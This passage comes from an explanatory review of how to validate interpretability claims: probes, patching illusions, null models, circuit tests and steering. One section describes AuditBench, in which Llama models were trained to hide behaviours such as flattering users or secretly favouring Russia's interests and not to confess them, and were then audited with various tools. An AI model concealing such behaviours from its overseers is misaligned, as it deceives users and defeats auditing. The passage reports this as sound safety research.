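The patch used a difference in the first unit to switch on the second, which never happens on a real input. But v still looks like the direction that carries x, because the output is exactly what the network gives for the input 5.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They looked for a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. They applied it to an MLP layer, a small neural network inside the model, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. They also applied it to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

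| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers changed to the other name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *MLP layer* | | |
| Whole layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of the direction that later components read | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| *Residual stream* | | |
| All activations | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part of the direction that later components read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

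Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the output. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The researchers also found effective directions in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one isn't evidence that the layer has learned anything about name order.

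The same mechanism may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing a layer's weights even when the layer didn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that, in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, one popular editing method does almost the same thing as an intervention along a single direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

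### Is the result an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such cases interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the term. They argue that the third unit in the tiny network, which clearly carries the signal, would fail the same check. Dropping the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

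This calculation depends on leaving the vector short. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the tiny network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same vector. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, a better result than the genuine one's. Either way, the check can't separate the two directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP layer, where about three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions can't affect the output.

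Wu and colleagues also regard a 4.2% change in answers as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about the interpretation. Wu and colleagues think activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and that directions mixing this variation with the kind later layers use are just facts about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the misleading direction and the genuine one is artificial in the tiny network, where rotating the coordinates would make the first look like the second.

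Their argument is stronger for GPT-2, where patching the whole layer had no useful effect and random weights worked as well. This is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use the MLP direction for this task, but it doesn't count against the claim that a researcher can use the direction to influence the model.

Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained to change "Paris" to "Rome" may do no more than produce the answer "Rome", and it might not work for any other landmark.

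### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Some researchers use interventions to test whether a model implements a whole algorithm. They write down a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the names in a sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA. They then train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Next, they swap those coordinates between two inputs, convert back to activations and run the rest of the model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm.

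*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test means little if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. It proves that a perfect map then always exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activations exist for every possible output. Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table that recognizes each input and sends each swap to activations that give the required answer.

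The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the name task described above. With a small neural network as the map, accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of the largest model's training, even though that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy on a random network.

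A flexible map can evidently learn the task itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's large probe learned random part-of-speech tags. Linear maps were more informative, because their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. But they sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that they had also learned some of the task.

Testing on new examples helps with this problem. When the test sentences used names absent from the training data, the flexible map's accuracy was low. But the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer still had its effect on new names and templates, so good results on new examples don't rule out a misleading direction.

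### Several explanations with perfect scores

Incompatible algorithms may also pass the same intervention test. The function XOR, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different steps but give identical outputs.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could list every possible circuit, meaning every subset of the network's neurons and connections. When they ran each circuit on its own, 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Those 85 had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates per circuit.

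They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. When tested with interventions, 159 such matches scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had tested only one of the algorithms would have found flawless causal evidence for it.

The number of perfect matches grew with network size, from a median of 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Some matches differ only in where they place the same algorithm, so the counts overstate how many different algorithms fit.

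These networks are also tiny, and large language models may behave differently. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that models trained on more tasks might have fewer. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

### Steering that fails on some inputs

Steering is an intervention meant to control a model rather than explain it. A researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it generates text, hoping to make a behavior more or less likely. In one common method, the vector is the average difference between activations on examples that show the behavior and on examples that don't. This method applies the average offset from the analogy research to a language model.

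In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering that works on average can have little effect, or the opposite effect, on individual inputs. These failures can't be seen in the average alone. For example, if steering raises a score by 1 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 30, the score still rises by 0.55 on average.

Braun tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual training examples pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. Fournier and colleagues calculated the same quantity for word offsets, so a consistent direction seems to matter for control as well as for analogies. Steering also worked better when the vector's direction clearly separated examples with the behavior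 from examples without it.

Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced steering vectors that pointed in distinctly different directions for the same behavior but worked about equally well overall. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the model's one direction for a behavior. The two-choice format limits this conclusion because it doesn't test what the model would write freely.

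### Comparing interventions at equal strength

One intervention may have a larger effect than another only because the researcher made it stronger. A fair comparison requires matching their strength, but the result can depend on how the researcher measures strength.

In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. An SAE's encoder gives one list of latent values for an activation, but other lists can reconstruct the activation at least as well. The team built patches from both kinds of list, using the same group of latents, and compared their effects on the choice between "is" and "are". They counted a patch as successful if it reversed which of the two words was more probable, even if the model gave some other word a higher probability than either.

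They matched the strength of the patches in two main ways. One was to give them equal length. The other was to make them change the model's predictions by the same overall amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P₀(w) ln [P₀(w) / P₁(w)]

where P₀(w) and P₁(w) are the probabilities of the next word w before and after the patch, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

On 304 new inputs for Llama, the encoder's patch succeeded 175 times. When the alternative patch had the same length, it failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one where the encoder's patch had failed. When the two patches had equal divergence instead, they had the same outcome on every input, and the average gap between their effects fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits. The choice of latent values therefore seems to matter sometimes when the patches are matched by length, but hardly at all when they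 are matched by divergence.

Equal divergence may not be the better standard, because it uses the model's output on the input being tested. That output includes the probabilities of "is" and "are", so the agreement is partly built in. When the researchers left those two words out of the calculation, the gap rose to 0.029 and two successes disappeared. On a separate task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", this version made the patches agree less than they had with no matching. On 24 inputs from that task, matching the length separately at each position in the text gave the smallest gap.

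Matching can also fail, and leaving out the failures makes the comparison look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues built some alternative patches to differ from the encoder's while having the same length. In one Gemma model, matching for equal divergence reduced the average gap for these patches from 0.752 to 0.028, but only on the 478 of 504 inputs where matching worked. When they extended the search in several settings, the inputs they recovered generally had larger gaps. The analogy test had a similar problem when programs skipped questions that contained rare words.

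### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

A stricter design requires an intervention to be selective. The causal editing score for SAEs comes from RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Jing Huang and co-workers. One half of the score, cause, measures whether an intervention changes the intended attribute of a city, and the other half, isolation, measures whether it leaves the city's other attributes alone.

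| Intervention | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy everything from the other city | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change only the intended attribute | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores are idealized, but they show why the second requirement matters. Copying everything would pass an ordinary patching test, as in the Eiffel Tower example, but here it scores no better than leaving the model alone. A patch that does too little and one that does too much can have the same average, so a researcher needs to report both parts of the score.

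Isolation covers only the attributes in the benchmark, and a patch might disturb others. Selectivity also doesn't remove the need for a null model. Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to any algorithm, including one that keeps a city's country and language in separate variables, so a flexible enough map could in principle pass this test on a network that has no such variables.

Interventions are most decisive when changing a direction that a probe has found does not affect the network's output. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could detect tense in networks whose task did not require it. If changing the direction leaves such a network's output the same, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network uses that direction. If the output does change, the direction can affect the network, but a researcher still has to show that it does so on ordinary inputs.

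## What should a stronger validation protocol contain?

A stronger protocol has to show how a method would score if the claim were false. It needs more than one comparison, because each guards against a different error.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the result that would refute it | Using a score to support a broader claim than the test can |
| 2. List every exclusion and give it to the baselines too | Crediting a method with answers that the scoring rules supplied |
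| 3. Run a baseline that lacks the claimed ingredient | Mistaking similarity or wording for structure |
| 4. Shuffle the pairing but keep the classes | Mistaking two clusters of words for a relation between them |
| 5. Run the full analysis on null models | Mistaking information in the input for something the model learned |
| 6. Report each category and its margin over the baseline | Letting a few easy categories carry the average |
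| 7. Test on data built to break surface cues | Mistaking a cue, such as format, for the property |
| 8. Repeat over seeds and correct for multiple tests | Reporting luck as a finding |
| 9. Intervene if the claim is causal | Assuming that a model uses whatever a probe can read |

### The dead salmon and four kinds of failure

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

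*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that yields an explanation of a system known to lack the mechanism in question. It distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the analogy tests and their successors provide examples of each.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, data or settings, or nobody corrected for multiple tests | A different SAE variant scores best in each set of training runs |
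| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | No single offset fits both sofa : couch and couch : sofa |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different algorithms for XOR both pass an intervention test |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A high analogy score serves as proof of parallel offsets |

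Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models expose many of the mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because better estimates of uncertainty don't remove it.

### A claim that could fail

Lee and colleagues' advice to fix the model, the place, the feature and the data is a good start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds three choices: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. For a linear truth probe, the question is which label goes with which activations, the allowed explanations are linear formulas, and the error is the share of statements the probe gets wrong. These choices don't cover what happens when someone changes the activations, so the probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses them.

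Researchers should also check that an empty explanation would fail their test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics, where a simplified model of a system is supposed to predict its own future. The researchers tested a model that replaces every state of the system with zero. It predicts its own future perfectly because it stays at zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems (the five failures were numerical accidents). When the researchers also required the model to preserve quantities they had chosen beforehand, it failed on all 129.

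Researchers can strengthen a protocol by writing down the analysis and thresholds before they see any results. Mahale did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) for circuit discovery, in which a program looks for the part of a network that performs a task. Using GPT-2 Small and the task about Mary and John, Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Each resulting circuit was turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, such as which layers matter most. The plan allowed at most 20% of pairs of analyses to give different statements, but 73% did.

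The same study shows why a report should disclose its exclusions. In 8,279 of the 15,840 analyses, no circuit met a rule about size, so those analyses produced no statement. The rule excluded 0.3% of the analyses that used one of the four scores for circuits and 78% of those that used another. As a result, the first score accounted for a quarter of the planned analyses but 52% of the surviving ones. Readers could not have known this if Mahale had not disclosed it.

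### Shuffling only what the claim is about

A good shuffle destroys the claimed structure and keeps everything else that could raise the score. The pairing consistency score meets this standard because it changes only which words are paired with each other.

A cruder shuffle can be far too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical quantities inside networks that solve equations from physics. These quantities vary smoothly from place to place, and shuffling their values among places destroys the smoothness. Every quantity tested therefore beat its shuffled version by more than five standard deviations, whether or not the network had learned it during training. The researchers instead compared their results with scores from networks that had random weights or had learned different equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of those scores.

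*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) used two shuffles in a study of gene networks. One shuffled the labels. The stricter one rewired the network but kept each gene's number of links, so a method couldn't beat it just by detecting which genes have many links.

### Null models and a test

Unlike a shuffle, which changes the data, most null models change the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several null models, each suited to a different question.

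| Null model | What a researcher can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Whether the result needs any training |
| Trained word embeddings, random weights in later layers | Whether the information was already in the embeddings |
| Random weights in one block | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Whether the result depends on particular directions |
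| Partly trained model | Whether the result appears before the model can do the task |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the method finds patterns in noise |

A null model is useful only if it could change the score. Rotating the activations, for example, does not test a linear probe's accuracy, because a new probe trained on the rotated activations can learn weights rotated in the same way and score exactly as before.

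The paper also gives a simple significance test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained model and on B null models, then computes

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 null models, it is 0.0099. If three of the 100 match the trained model, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04.

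The paper's sentiment probes on BERT failed this test at every layer, and its location probes on Pythia-160m passed it in the final layers. For location, the embeddings alone were about 100 standard deviations better than guessing, while the final trained layers were about 25 standard deviations better than random ones. The actual improvement over random layers was slight, and the figure of 25 is so large partly because the random copies differ little from one another. Researchers should therefore report the raw difference alongside the p-value.

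Large effects can also disappear altogether. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. At least 15 improved AUROC by more than 0.03 and then failed against strict null models. One improved AUROC in all 24 comparisons, by 0.079 on average, but did not survive in any of six splits of the data.

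A badly matched null can also make discovered circuits look less stable than chance. When Mahale compared discovered circuits with random ones of the same sizes, pairs of discovered circuits led to different statements 73% of the time and pairs of random ones 68%. Large circuits lowered the random rate, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27% of the time and the random ones 42%.

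### Luck and the analyst's choices

If a researcher runs m independent tests at the 5% level and nothing is there to find, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^m

which is 64% for 20 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Someone who probes 24 layers would then need p to be below 0.05/24, or 0.0021, and the formula for p can't go that low with fewer than 479 null models. A cheaper way is to find the best layer of each null model too, and compare best with best in a single test.

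*ICON decomposition* (2026), a study of the shortcuts that neural networks rely on, combined this correction with repetition. The researchers divided the same participants in five overlapping ways, so the five results weren't independent. They counted an effect only if the largest of its five p-values was below the corrected threshold.

A stronger protocol should vary choices in the analysis, such as the score used to judge circuits, as well as the random seed. In Mahale's experiment, the seed determined which prompts the program used. Fixing the seed lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the score lowered it by 14 points. The two most common conclusions were that the behavior was in the early layers (41% of analyses) and that it was in the late layers (28%). Repeating one analysis with many seeds would have revealed little of this disagreement. However,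 the result comes from one small model and one task, and much of the disagreement goes away when circuits are the same size, as the 27% above shows.

### Passing a null is not enough

A method can reject every null model and still accept wrong interpretations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested this with SAEs for two Pythia models. The researchers labeled each latent with the next word that was most overrepresented when the latent was active, and accepted the label if that word was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 null latents, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real latents.

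They then removed accepted latents from the model's activations one at a time. If a latent's assigned meaning was right, removing it should have made the model worse at predicting that word in particular. This happened for 45% of the accepted latents and 0.5% of matched controls, so the rule was informative but far from reliable. The share for accepted latents ranged from 24% to 58% across the four layers. Some of the unsupported meanings may still be right, because removing a latent has little effect if other latents carry the same information.

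That kind of redundancy also causes non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who sets the units outside a circuit to zero finds that A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the network's behavior. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no neutral rule can break the tie because the two are interchangeable.

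A different intervention can separate the candidate explanations. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation "only B matters" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes "only A matters" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates. When several candidates remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

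### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into tests that a circuit can fail. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit alone and the full model should be about equally likely to do better.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
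- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added as padding. This test includes a Bonferroni correction, because it covers many connections.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into a model and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
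|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing the documentation of a program | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 Small, and the other discovered circuits come from toy models. Failing doesn't mean that the GPT-2 circuits are arbitrary, because in a more lenient test against 100 random circuits, both matched the full model's behavior better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about half of the connections from the circuit for years, and 20% from the one for names, without making either circuit less faithful to the model.

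The equivalence and independence tests share a weakness. A circuit passes unless the data show a clear departure from the ideal, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

### Blind tests with planted answers

All these comparisons are substitutes for knowing the right answer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real language models. Researchers therefore build networks whose circuits they already know. For the benchmark InterpBench, they write a small program, compile it into a network's weights, and train a second network to have the same circuit with weights more like those of an ordinary model.

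Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task and tested how well various methods ranked its connections above the others. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81. Patching every connection separately, which is slow but exact, scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. Yet on GPT-2, where the true circuit is unknown, the same patching method best reproduced the model's behavior, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for patching. Random rankings should also average 0.5, so the 0.44 shows that a single known circuit is a noisy test. Still, a researcher with only the GPT-2 result would have had no reason to doubt the method.

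A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable in a model's activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants substantially improved results on this part with non-linear methods. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible maps can find an algorithm in a random network, so researchers need to compare these gains with a null model before treating them as evidence of better explanations.

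Benchmarks with planted answers need baselines too. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain the 163 components of 84 InterpBench circuits and sort each one into one of five roles. The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% of the roles right. Of the components, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention components. Three of the roles (mapper, combiner and indicator) account for exactly 120 components, and the other two (aggregator and router) for exactly 43, which suggests that a component's type narrows down its role. If so, an agent that always answered "mapper" for an MLP and "aggregator" for attention would get 104 of 163 right, or 64%, without running any experiment, compared with 67% for the weakest agent tested.

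A correct description of what a whole circuit does is harder to guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83% of these descriptions right and the weakest agent got 25%, so the better agents had evidently learned something from the circuits.

Other researchers plant behaviors instead of circuits. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right. Ten guesses leave some room for luck, so the useful comparison is between an investigator with a given tool and one that could only chat.

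| Investigator's tools | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and a helper that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0 |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The 58% covers groups of models with very different success rates. With that tool, the investigator succeeded 87% of the time on the easiest group to audit, whose models had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behavior and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chatting by more than 2.1 points. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group, but on average lowered it on models with the stronger training.

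### A worked example

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model represents truth as a direction at layer 20 and that the model uses this direction to answer questions. The researcher trained a linear probe on equal numbers of true and false statements about cities, companies and animals, and chose the layer using separate data. All the scores below are invented.

| Test | Invented result | What the researcher can still claim |
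|---|---|---|
| Probe on new statements | 92% correct, where guessing gets 50% | A linear formula can predict the labels from the activations |
| Text-only classifier | 74% | The activations add 18 points to what word counts provide |
| Probes on 20 random networks | 78% on average, 81% at most | Training the model added about 14 points |
| Margin over random networks by topic | Cities 22 points, companies 16, animals 4 | Training mostly added information about cities and companies |
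| Negated statements | 55% | The probe detects something that goes with truth when the statement has no "not" |
| Moving activations along the direction | 12% of answers change, against 9% for random directions of equal length | There is little evidence that the model uses the direction |

The trained model beats all 20 random networks, so p is 0.048. That is statistically significant, but the margin is 14 points instead of the 42 we would get by comparing the model with guessing.

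The results on negated statements are the strongest evidence against the claim that the probe tracks truth. A probe that tracked truth should score about 92% on them, and one that ignored the word "not" would score about 8%. This probe scored 55%, so negation affects its answers but doesn't reliably reverse them.

The researcher started with a claim about truth and about how the model answers questions. The results support only the narrower claim that, for plain statements about cities and companies, one layer contains more linearly readable information about the labels than a random network would. The model might still represent truth in some other direction. A probe trained on both plain and negated statements might find it, but the researcher would have to repeat the steps for that new claim.

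### Objections to the protocol

Random networks keep much of the information in their input, so a small margin over them doesn't mean that the trained model lacks that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own part-of-speech results. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, therefore uses random networks only to measure what training adds. Random networks are the right comparison for a claim about what a model has learned, but too strict a standard for a claim that the information is merely present.

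Random networks can also be too weak a baseline. They lack everything that training provides, so outperforming them doesn't isolate the specific property a researcher wants to test. In the Othello experiments, guessing each square's most likely color was a stronger baseline. The best solution is to add closer comparisons, such as the networks *PhysSAE* took from other equations, and to report the margin over the strongest baseline.

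Models with planted answers may not resemble natural ones. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior, which supports this worry. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed gradually. Khan and colleagues also tried their agents on an arithmetic circuit in an ordinary model, Llama 3 8B, and the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. But other researchers had already published that circuit, so the agent may have remembered some of the answers. For now, failure to find a planted answer is a good reason to distrust a method, but success shows only that the method can work under favorable conditions.

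Controls take time, although often less than one might expect. In the truth example, a word-count classifier and a few hundred negated statements would have exposed most of the problem in an afternoon. Rotating activations, randomizing one block and shuffling labels require no retraining of the language model, and the significance test works with 20 null models. Controls for SAEs take longer because the researcher has to train a new SAE for every null network, as the *PhysSAE* team did. Not every study needs the full list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

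If an explanation helps people predict and control a model, it may not matter whether it is the only one or the true one. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic position seriously after finding many perfect explanations of tiny networks, and they read Wu and colleagues' defense of their intervention method as partly pragmatic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares the position. It is reasonable, but it still requires controls, because usefulness has to be measured against a baseline. In one group of *AuditBench* models, an SAE helped the investigator detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting alone. Two tools that only prompted the model managed 15 of 16.

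Some uses also require stable explanations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and Mahale argues that this documentation is of little use if a second analyst with the same tools would contradict it. An engineer who wants to steer a model can choose whichever explanation works, but an auditor who has to say which layers produced a decision can't choose between "early" and "late" that way.
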